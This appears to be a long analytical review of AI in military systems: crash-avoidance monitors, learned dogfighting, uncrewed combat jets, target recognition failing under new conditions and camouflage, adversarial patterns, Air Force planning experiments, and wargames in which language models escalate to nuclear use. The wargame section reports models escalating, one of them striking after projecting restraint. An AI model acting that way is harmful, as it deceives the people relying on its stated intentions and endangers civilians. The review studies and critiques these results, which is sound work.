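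To learn what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly toward terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that these flights set a "nuisance budget", the time between when an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment the aircraft can still clear the ground. Earlier systems had used height instead of time. A budget of 1.5 seconds would equal about 265 metres of height in a 45-degree dive but only 33 metres in a 5-degree dive at the same speed. A fixed height would therefore be either far too cautious in the shallow dive or too late in the steep one. Errors in the navigation data, the terrain map and the predicted manoeuvre have to fit within the budget.

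Test crews simulated each run before flying it. They started with a time margin of at least four seconds and gradually reduced it, but never below 1.5 seconds. The 2010 programme included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Engineers later adjusted the predictions and height margins to extend the protection and reduce needless activations.

Hobbs and colleagues recount a famous case from May 2016, in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

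Lockheed Martin counts 12 saves, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, since the system entered service in late 2014. The count is probably years out of date, because the same page describes the system's introduction on the F-35 in June 2019 as a future event. The page does not report how many equipped aircraft crashed anyway or how many false activations occurred in service, so it cannot be used to calculate how often the system fails or intervenes unnecessarily. The widely quoted figure of 98% does not give a failure rate either, because Lyons and colleagues describe it as a design goal: the system should be able to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before.

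The saves are still strong evidence. A computer that pulls an unconscious pilot out of a dive has very likely prevented a death. For most claims about military AI, it is less clear what would have happened otherwise.

Two F-16 crashes show why the condition about sensors matters. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In December 2020, an F-16 pilot on a night training mission over Michigan lost satellite tracking shortly after take-off and tried to realign the navigation system in flight, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*. The pilot became disoriented and died in the crash. The U.S. Air Force Accident Investigation Board (2021) found that the pilot's failure to recover caused the crash, and that fixation and the degraded GPS contributed. In December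 2023, another F-16 crashed in bad weather near Kunsan, South Korea, after its combined GPS and inertial unit failed and the pilot lost the main flight instruments, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*.

These findings show that one fault can both disorient a pilot and remove the data that an automatic rescue needs. If Auto GCAS cannot establish its position reliably, its first rule weighs against manoeuvring at all. The findings do not attribute either crash to Auto GCAS, and neither counts as a known failure of it.

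### Learned air combat in the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put learned controllers into a real fighter, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it while safety pilots sit aboard. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when the X-62A first flew against a crewed aircraft, in a dogfight within visual range. DARPA's *ACE* reports that the combat demonstrations continued in 2024.

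The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits this pace to the aircraft's "safety trip system", which let the team update a learned agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. In a test aircraft of this kind, a safety trip disconnects the experimental software when the aircraft crosses a set limit, and the safety pilot continues flying with the ordinary controls. The trip works the same way whichever agent is flying, so it has the independence from the controller that Hobbs and colleagues describe.

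According to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, the safety pilots never had to take over, but the programme did not disclose who won the engagements. The absence of takeovers is encouraging but hard to interpret without the trip limits and the number of times the agents reached them. The software also changed over the 21 flights, so they were not repeated trials of one system. Even if they had been, 21 flights without a takeover would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a takeover rate of up to 13% per flight.

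The trials support the claim that learned agents can fly close to another aircraft when trained people and an automatic trip stand ready to intervene. Edwards Air Force Base presents them as proof of a broader claim, that "non-deterministic" AI can be used safely in dogfighting. But the trials show little about how the agents would perform against an enemy pilot who has studied them, or in an aircraft with nobody aboard.

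### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

Since then, similar software has flown aircraft without a pilot aboard. In a December 2025 test, Hivemind, a program from the US company Shield AI, flew two of the US Navy's BQM-177A jets, which normally serve as targets. Shield AI (2026) describes the test as the last event in a campaign that began by checking the aircraft's basic control laws. NAVAIR (2026), the navy's aviation command, stresses that the jets flew beyond the remote operator's visual range.

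The US Air Force's programme centres on Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, describes the first flight test of one of these jets, Anduril's YFQ-44A, as semiautonomous. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the aircraft had switched between Shield AI's Hivemind software and Anduril's own, Lattice, during a single flight. Easy switching lets the air force replace poor software quickly, but a pilot's experience of flying alongside the aircraft under one system may be a poor guide to how it will behave under the other.

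The U.S. Air Force reports that a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in July 2026 (*Test phase*, 2026). In early October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level orders, and its software worked out how to fly and carried out simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, 2026). According to Shield AI, its Hivemind software flew several of the air force's uncrewed aircraft in formation on 26 October (Comoglio, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, 2026). The aircraft also practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026). A competing aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, has since fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay at a digital target (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first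 CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 2026).

These flights show rapid progress in flying, keeping formation and releasing weapons. The public accounts, mostly from the makers and the air force, describe milestones rather than failure rates. They also do not show how much of Hivemind or Lattice is learned and how much is written rules. A shot at a digital target tests whether the missile leaves the aircraft safely, but not whether the software can tell a real enemy from a friend.

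### Joining learned perception to written rules

Neuro-symbolic methods combine neural networks with rules or logic, usually to let the network handle raw data and the rules handle knowledge that people can state. Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, give a general formula, which in simplified form is:

y = g(f(x), z)

f(x) is the network's output for the input x, z is a rule or other symbolic information, and g is a function that combines them. Suppose f(x) is the probability that an object is a military truck, and z is 1 if the object is on the grounds of a listed hospital and 0 if not. If g multiplies f(x) by (1 − z), a score of 0.9 drops to 0 on hospital grounds and stays at 0.9 elsewhere. Other designs build rules into the network itself or link its outputs to a knowledge graph, a map of concepts and the relations between them.

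Hagos and Rawat expect such systems to drive the "AI-powered battlefield of the future", but this is a forecast, made in a survey of potential military uses. Researchers have demonstrated the approach on civilian problems such as answering questions about images, where one part of the program recognises the objects and another reasons about them. In military use, the looser combination is already common. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, applies user-defined rules to the output of learned detectors. In Hagos and Rawat's military examples, closer integration, in which a system reasons reliably about a battle from what its networks perceive, is still a proposal.

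Adding rules makes part of a system readable, and an engineer can prove that the truck's score will be 0 whenever z is 1. Whether this protects a hospital depends on where z comes from. The rule will protect the hospital if z comes from the object's measured position and a correct list of hospitals. But if z comes from a second network that looks for red cross emblems, and that network misses a muddy one, z is 0 and the score stays at 0.9.

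### Why the ground is easier to avoid than an unlawful target

The rule "do not hit the ground" suits a runtime monitor because engineers can measure the ground's height beforehand. Auto GCAS does not need to recognise anything or deal with disguise. Its data can be wrong, for example when a terrain map omits a mast built last month, but these errors have little to do with whatever led the pilot into the dive, apart from shared faults such as a loss of GPS.

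The rule "attack only lawful targets" cannot be checked against such a measurement. To enforce it, the monitor has to identify the object, which is the judgement it was supposed to check. Suppose a recogniser labels 90 out of 100 ambulances correctly and the other 10 as military trucks. A rule against attacking ambulances would protect only the 90. Even a valid proof that the weapon never fires at anything labelled "ambulance" would leave the other 10 exposed.

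A second recogniser helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each misses ten ambulances in 100. If their mistakes are independent, one in 100 will get past both on average. If they learned from similar pictures and the second misses eight of the ten that the first missed, eight will get past both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to such shared faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor. It extends the monitor design from control to perception in autonomous systems. This extension is more promising for a self-driving car than for a weapon. The car must brake for anything solid in its path, and a simple program can often detect such obstacles from distances alone, whereas a weapon needs to distinguish an ambulance from an armoured vehicle of the same size.

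Even perfect recognition of objects would not be enough to determine whether an attack is lawful. Under the law of armed conflict, a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, and a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Nobody has written these judgements as a numerical threshold on sensor readings.

The backup, by contrast, can be simpler for a weapon than for an aircraft, because before launch it only has to hold fire. That is a safe default for a drone searching for trucks. But if a ship holds fire when a missile is 20 seconds away, its crew may die, so a monitor that blocks every doubtful shot replaces the danger of a mistaken shot with the danger of being hit.

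Armed forces can still use monitors to enforce the mission limits that sensors measure well. A monitor can block a launch outside a permitted area, after a set time, within a given distance of a listed hospital or without an operator's consent. These limits reduce the number of people a weapon could harm by mistake. But the monitor will allow a shot at an ambulance misidentified as a military target if the shot meets these limits.

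## Laboratory tests of learned target recognition

Because no theory predicts how well a learned model will do, researchers test recognisers on images of known objects. The scores depend heavily on how closely the test images resemble the training images.

### How researchers score recognition

In an invented example, a drone photographs an area in 10,000 image tiles, of which 20 contain a missile launcher. A recogniser flags 18 of those 20 tiles, but also 180 tiles with no launcher. Its recall, the share of real targets that it finds, is 18/20 = 90%. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 18/198 = 9%. Its accuracy, the share of all tiles that it labels correctly, is 98.2%, which is lower than the 99.8% that a program would score if it never flagged anything.

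If the operators raise the confidence required for a flag, the program might find only 12 launchers and raise 6 false alarms. Recall falls to 60% and precision rises to 67%, while accuracy hardly changes. An analyst who checks every flag may prefer the first setting, because missing six more launchers is worse than looking at 180 empty tiles. A weapon that fires at every flag would make 180 strikes on places with no launcher if it used the first setting.

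Precision also depends on how common targets are. If half the tiles contained a launcher, the program at its first setting would have 98% precision. Many test sets have an even higher share of targets, and in the radar tests below every image contains a vehicle. A high score on such a set does not show how many false alarms the program would raise over empty countryside.

A detector has to locate objects as well as name them, and researchers usually score it by average precision (AP). They vary the confidence threshold, record the precision at each level of recall and average the results, often over several classes of object (mAP). A detection usually counts if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. A box of the right size shifted sideways by 30% of its width scores 0.54 and just passes. A stricter version averages AP over overlap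 thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. An AP of 57 out of 100 therefore doesn't mean that the detector finds 57% of the vehicles. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection under changed conditions, adds that missing a critical object can have far worse consequences than a small change in the average suggests.

### Radar images, from MSTAR to ATRNet-STAR

Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path into an image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. MSTAR, a 1990s image set showing ten military vehicles, has been the main test of vehicle recognition in such images for more than 25 years. In its standard test, researchers train a model on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks now score about 99% on this test.

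A network can get much of that score without seeing the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the centre of every image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on the frames. The network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces this shortcut to similarities between the backgrounds in the training and test images. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) points to another flaw, that researchers know all the test images beforehand and can tune their methods to them.

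A network can also identify targets from the vehicle alone. Shaya's network scored 98.5% when it saw only the central square of the image. The 99% on full images therefore does not show whether a network used the vehicle or the background, and that is likely to make a large difference to its accuracy in a new place. The same doubt applies to MSTAR's harder tests. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that many algorithms have also reached peak performance on tests with different versions of the same vehicle, but under the same ideal conditions.

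Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, with four downward viewing angles and two radar bands. They report 194,324 images, though Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The table gives the best accuracy any of ten models reached in each test, where guessing would score 2.5%.

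| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| Downward angle: 15° in training, 30° to 60° in the test | 43.1% |
| Scene: open ground in training; city, factory and woodland in the test | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle: a 60° sector in training, the other 300° in the test | 29.0% |

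The models in the changed tests had fewer training images, but this cannot explain the largest drops. The polarisation and downward-angle tests both used 24,361 training images, yet the best score was 85% for polarisation and 43% for downward angle. The 96.4% score probably overstates accuracy, because a random split puts nearly identical images of the same vehicle in both the training and test sets.

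Shaya repeated the scene test with a different training recipe. Accuracy was 96.8% on new images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. Showing the network only a square around each vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. This recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost, but the background's share of the loss may be larger, because the square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle about 45, which left a lot of ground in view. Nearby buildings and trees can also hide part of a vehicle or add their own echoes.

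In another experiment, Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the downward angle. Networks trained at a single angle were 83% to 89% accurate at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Armed forces compare radar images with a reference library, which will have gaps. In the last experiment, the most worrying for a user, Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but on images of the other ten only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network recognised those ten types 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training images at the test angle. It misidentified nine in ten of their images as one of the 30 well-covered types, which it recognised 69% of the time. An operator who had checked the network on those 30 types would have had little reason to suspect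 its results for the other ten.

### Photographs and thermal images

Detectors that work on ordinary photographs lose accuracy in similar ways. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 video frames of soldiers, tanks and other vehicles. The frames came from a European Defence Fund project that had not published them, so none of the detectors could have been trained on them. The detectors only had to find objects and label them "person" or "vehicle". The best reached an average precision of 29 at the usual overlap threshold. On small objects seen from the air, none reached 10 by a stricter measure.

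These figures make the detectors look somewhat worse than they were. In some cases, a detector found a tank but drew its box without the gun barrel, which lowered the overlap score. None of the detectors was trained for this task, so the test shows how well a downloaded detector performs rather than the best an army could build.

A change of region affects the detection of even ordinary cars. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, trained four detectors on aerial photographs of New Zealand and tested them in Utah, where their average precision ranged from 53 to 63. Detectors that search for whatever a written description names scored only 9 to 18. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) also reports that such detectors do much worse on the more crowded and varied sets of satellite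 images.

The size of the loss can depend on the direction of the change. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares two thermal cameras. A detector trained on images from the InfraTec camera scored 61 on images from the FLIR camera, almost as well as a detector trained on FLIR images (63). In the opposite direction, the detector trained on FLIR images scored 46 on InfraTec images, compared with 69 for the one trained on InfraTec images. A buyer who tested only the first switch would conclude that changing cameras was harmless.

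Some losses are smaller. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting surface landmines from drones and ground robots, found that every detector did worse on shifted data, but the most robust detector's score fell only from 88 to 80.

### The Air Force's 90% and 25%

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental recognition program that failed when conditions changed (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. It then searched for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

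The 90% figure was the program's own confidence, not a measured score, though people often repeat the story as a fall in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The program was badly calibrated on the new data. Defense One reports only that it had "performed well" before the change. Military Times later wrote that it scored 25% "in real conditions", a detail that is not in the original account.

Simpson did not identify the model or say how many images the test used, and it is unclear what "accurate" meant. If the program had to decide whether a missile was present, 25% is worse than tossing a coin. If the figure was precision, three in four of the program's detections were false, and if it was recall, the program missed three in four missiles. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from this account which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson blamed the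 training data, which is plausible because a 30-degree change of angle more than halved accuracy in Shaya's tests. The story is an example of misplaced confidence, but it cannot support an estimate of how often such programs fail.

### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

Ordinary camouflage makes learned models less accurate. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. By the stricter measure, its mAP was 87 on other uncamouflaged vehicles and 57 on camouflaged ones. Foliage and netting lowered the score most. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was plainly visible, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart, whereas the same netting might hide a vehicle altogether from a distant drone.

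The pattern that hides a vehicle matters more than how much of the vehicle is hidden. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) covered parts of photographs with grey shapes. One model was 81% accurate on clear images. With 80% of the image covered, its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when the shapes were wide bars, but by 60 points when they were thin streaks imitating rain.

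An adversarial pattern is one computed specifically to mislead a model. Such patterns are powerful in digital tests, where researchers edit the image itself. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its patterns reduced average precision (AP) by more than 38%, though its physical check used only small printed models. For radar, *SAIPAS* (2025) reports a 69% success rate in deceiving one recogniser, but only in simulation and with full knowledge of the model under attack.

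Tests on real vehicles have produced conflicting results. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), printed patterns on cars lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present by 25% to 85%, depending on the car, the light and other conditions. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), a pattern on the roof of a Jeep had no apparent effect on detection from a drone. The researchers had expected such patterns to stop working above a certain height, where they occupy only a small part of the image. A RAND report on attacks against military AI cites an earlier review that found many of the scenarios in this research unrealistic or contrived. This evidence gives a commander more reason to worry about netting than about computed patterns.

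Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that camouflage and concealment greatly reduced correct attacks, particularly in combination with decoys, according to a US Army manual quoted by Finabel (2025), a European organisation for cooperation between armies. Those studies predate today's learned recognisers, but a recogniser that labels unfamiliar vehicles as familiar types, as Shaya's did, seems likely to mislabel a good dummy tank too.

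### How much of the loss developers can recover

Developers can try to add the missing conditions to the training data. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to paint camouflage onto their training photographs. This raised the mAP on real camouflaged vehicles from 57 to 70, recovering 44% of the loss caused by camouflage, without lowering the score on uncamouflaged vehicles. Drawing black bars across the photographs recovered about a fifth of the loss. The generator's pictures of multispectral camouflage, which is designed to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor, were poor and did not help. After the researchers adapted the generator with 14 pairs of example images and used more of its output, the score for that type rose from 75 to 80. However, the overall score on camouflaged vehicles was then 65 instead of 70, because the detector did worse on other types of camouflage.

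Fang and colleagues also used generated images in the Utah test, raising the scores of the detectors from New Zealand to between 69 and 75. Their method needs many photographs of the new region, each labeled as containing a vehicle or not. An army can collect these more easily for a border area in peacetime than for a city it has never flown over.

More variety in the training images does not always help. When Shaya spread a fixed number of radar images over two or three angles instead of one, accuracy at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle stayed at 56% to 58%. Shaya did not test whether a larger collection at every angle might do better. With thermal cameras, however, detectors trained on two other collections beat those trained on images from the test camera, at least under a lenient overlap threshold.

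Larger pretrained models are more robust in some tests. Van Woerden and colleagues averaged accuracy over every level of cover from 0% to 100% and divided the result by accuracy on clear images. Within one family of models, this ratio rose from 56% to 77% as model size grew from 90 million to 1.88 billion parameters, and accuracy on clear images rose too.

Further training on military vehicles gave a less useful gain. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of another model, its accuracy on clear images rose from 56% to 88%, but the ratio of its accuracy in simulated snow to its accuracy on clear images fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy in snow of 30% before retraining and 32% after. Nearly all of the improvement was on clear images, so a test on those alone would have led people to expect too much of the model in snow.

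Pretraining on radar images did not solve the scene problem either. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background more than a network pretrained on photographs did. With the vehicle removed from MSTAR images, SARATR-X still scored 79%, compared with 73% for the other network. In new scenes, it scored 17% in Shaya's test and 20% in Liu and colleagues' test. *SULAND v2* reports that a detector's design matters more than its number of parameters. General-purpose vision-language models may do better, and Liezenga and colleagues suggest exploring them in future work.

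There is less evidence on combining sensors. In the ATRNet-STAR test of downward angles, the training images covered two radar bands and four polarisations, yet the best accuracy was 43%. But the models judged each image separately, so the test does not measure how much a system would gain by comparing images of the same vehicle from different sensors.

Shaya proposes a remedy that does not require a better network. The angle of the aircraft's radar is known, so software can compare it with the angles in the library for each vehicle type and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. A few lines of code can enforce this operating envelope. The remedy would not work for camouflage, because no instrument on the aircraft measures how much netting the enemy has used.

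### Staged scenes and adapting enemies

Researchers arranged most of these scenes themselves. Liu and colleagues parked their civilian vehicles a set distance apart and collected most of their radar data on dry nights with little wind. Liezenga and colleagues had 80 videos from two sites, with all the aerial views from France and all the ground views from Norway, so their test cannot separate the effects of viewpoint and place. Stein and colleagues found only 303 suitable photographs of camouflaged vehicles on the web. Armed forces have larger collections, and their recognisers may do much better than public ones, or may fail on things that no public set contains. Only field records can show how accurate Project Maven or a drone's guidance is in combat.

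Fixed test sets do not include an enemy's reactions to the recogniser. By June 2026, Russian forces had begun to paint bold stripes on military vehicles to confuse Ukrainian drones. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that the paint makes the trucks look unlike the images the recogniser was trained on. He expects any one design to have a "brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the model on thousands of images of striped vehicles. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* describes a continuing cycle in which new paint follows each retraining. Neither account gives detection rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

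How long each new design stays useful depends on how fast the other side can gather or make training images. Stein and colleagues used 14 to 37 pairs of images to adapt their generator to each kind of camouflage, then produced about a thousand training pictures. Nobody has yet reported testing this method on striped trucks, but if it also works for them, a few dozen photographs from the front might be enough to begin retraining.

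## Experiments with language models in military planning and crises

Military planning problems rarely have a single correct answer, unlike the labelling tasks used to test recognisers. Researchers who test language models on staff work therefore ask officers to judge the plans, observe how the models behave in simulated crises, or measure how much the models' answers vary.

### Planning software against human crews

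In 2025, the US Air Force began a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams get about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compares the tools' results with those of crews working without them. Public accounts do not name the companies or give the number of tools that use language models, though Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, has discussed the risk that such models invent facts.

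The Air Force reported that in the first experiment AI made planning seven times faster and made no more mistakes than people did, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In the second, in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools that ranked the available weapons for each target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes 45-minute simulations in which battle managers tried the tools and gave feedback to developers, who often sat beside them.

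Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), which describes the software as about as accurate as people. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and officials estimated that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70% validity, about 90 of the roughly 300 solutions per problem would be unusable. Because the tools rank their solutions, a crew needs to look only at the first few, but the published figures do not show how many of those were valid.

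In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the programme, gave a more cautious account of the same experiment. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the crew took 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. It might, for example, plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. General Claude thought two weeks was too short to build in the necessary checks. His figures imply that the software was about 400 times faster per plan, whereas Ohlund put the gain in speed at sixteen-fold.

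The third experiment, in September 2025, required complete courses of action, including routes, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that American, Canadian and British operators typically took about 19 minutes, and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

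In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained why the comparison put the crews at a disadvantage. The Air Force chose problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and text for its software, and the time of under a minute does not include that work. The 48% is therefore a poor guide to how well experienced planners would do on familiar problems.

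The 97% is also the score of the best tool. The Air Force judged the plans itself and did not publish the other tools' scores. The best of several scores is often partly due to luck. If seven tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85% chance of being workable, the top score would average about 93%. Luck of this kind cannot explain a gap as large as that between 97% and 48%, but the winning tool may well do worse next time.

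General Claude's remark is consistent with these results. He was talking about the second experiment, which had a different task. Software that makes as many errors as people will also produce some unworkable plans. Ohlund's statement that his team saw no "hallucinations" in the third experiment does not contradict him, because overlooking the clouds is different from inventing a fact. But the third experiment did not show that the tools had overcome this weakness. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced its effects by hand, such as airfield closures or delays.

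In May 2026, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. The first recommended what action to take against a target, the second matched weapons to the action, and the third added the supporting forces. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and completed five or six with the tool's help. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the data was still under way. Neither account gives the share of plans that were workable. That share matters more here because errors from one tool carry over to the next.

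*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, a U.S. Air Force article by Henley, describes another DASH in July 2026, again with tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. The rules of engagement changed during the scenario, but the article gives no figures for speed or quality. Ohlund said the experiments were moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they make it harder for judges to agree on which plans are valid.

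### Nuclear crises between language models

In the best-known early study of language models in crises, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models act for several countries in a simulated conflict. The models tended to escalate, engaged in arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) says they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. In a later paper, Lamparth and other co-authors describe the result more mildly, as a difference in strategic tendencies and in views of how much aggression is appropriate. In both 2024 studies, the models chose from fixed lists of actions, and the models used are now obsolete.

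Payne's study used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

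The models chose from 30 actions that the prompt described only in words. Payne gave each action a number to score escalation. The scale ran from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting position, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear alerts and posturing began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of a strategic nuclear strike at 850. The wins in the table exclude games between copies of the same model, but the last three columns include them.

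| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, even when it was losing. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaces a player's action with a more escalatory one, and this rule twice turned GPT-5.2's choices, scored at 725 and 950, into all-out nuclear war.

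GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. The median score of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Its opponents often failed to foresee this change. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear strike, just before GPT-5.2 launched the nuclear attack that ended the game. A ministry that tested a planning tool only on problems without time pressure could similarly fail to foresee how the tool would behave under a deadline.

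The change in GPT-5.2's wins is only moderately strong evidence that the deadline mattered, because there were few games. If the deadline made no difference, a shift at least as large as the one from 0 of 4 to 6 of 8 would occur about 3% of the time. The change in escalation is more convincing, because GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game but in only 17% of cases without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

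Much of the models' reasoning also followed the prompt. Payne reports that the models reasoned about a closing window of opportunity in every game between a rising and a declining power, and counts this as support for a theory of how such powers behave. But the scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude Sonnet 4 cited in its reasoning. The briefing also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so a model that talked about being unpredictable may have been playing the role it was given. The prompt does not explain everything, since Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude Sonnet 4 in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none.

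No people played these games, so the results cannot show whether the models escalated more than people would have under the same rules. Payne contrasts the models' behaviour with the eight decades since 1945 in which no state has used a nuclear weapon. But unlike players in a game, leaders in real crises had reason to fear for their lives and countries. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have given a losing player little reason to make concessions. The study is stronger evidence that a model's restraint can disappear when the framing changes than that AI advisers would start a nuclear war.

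### The same question, asked again

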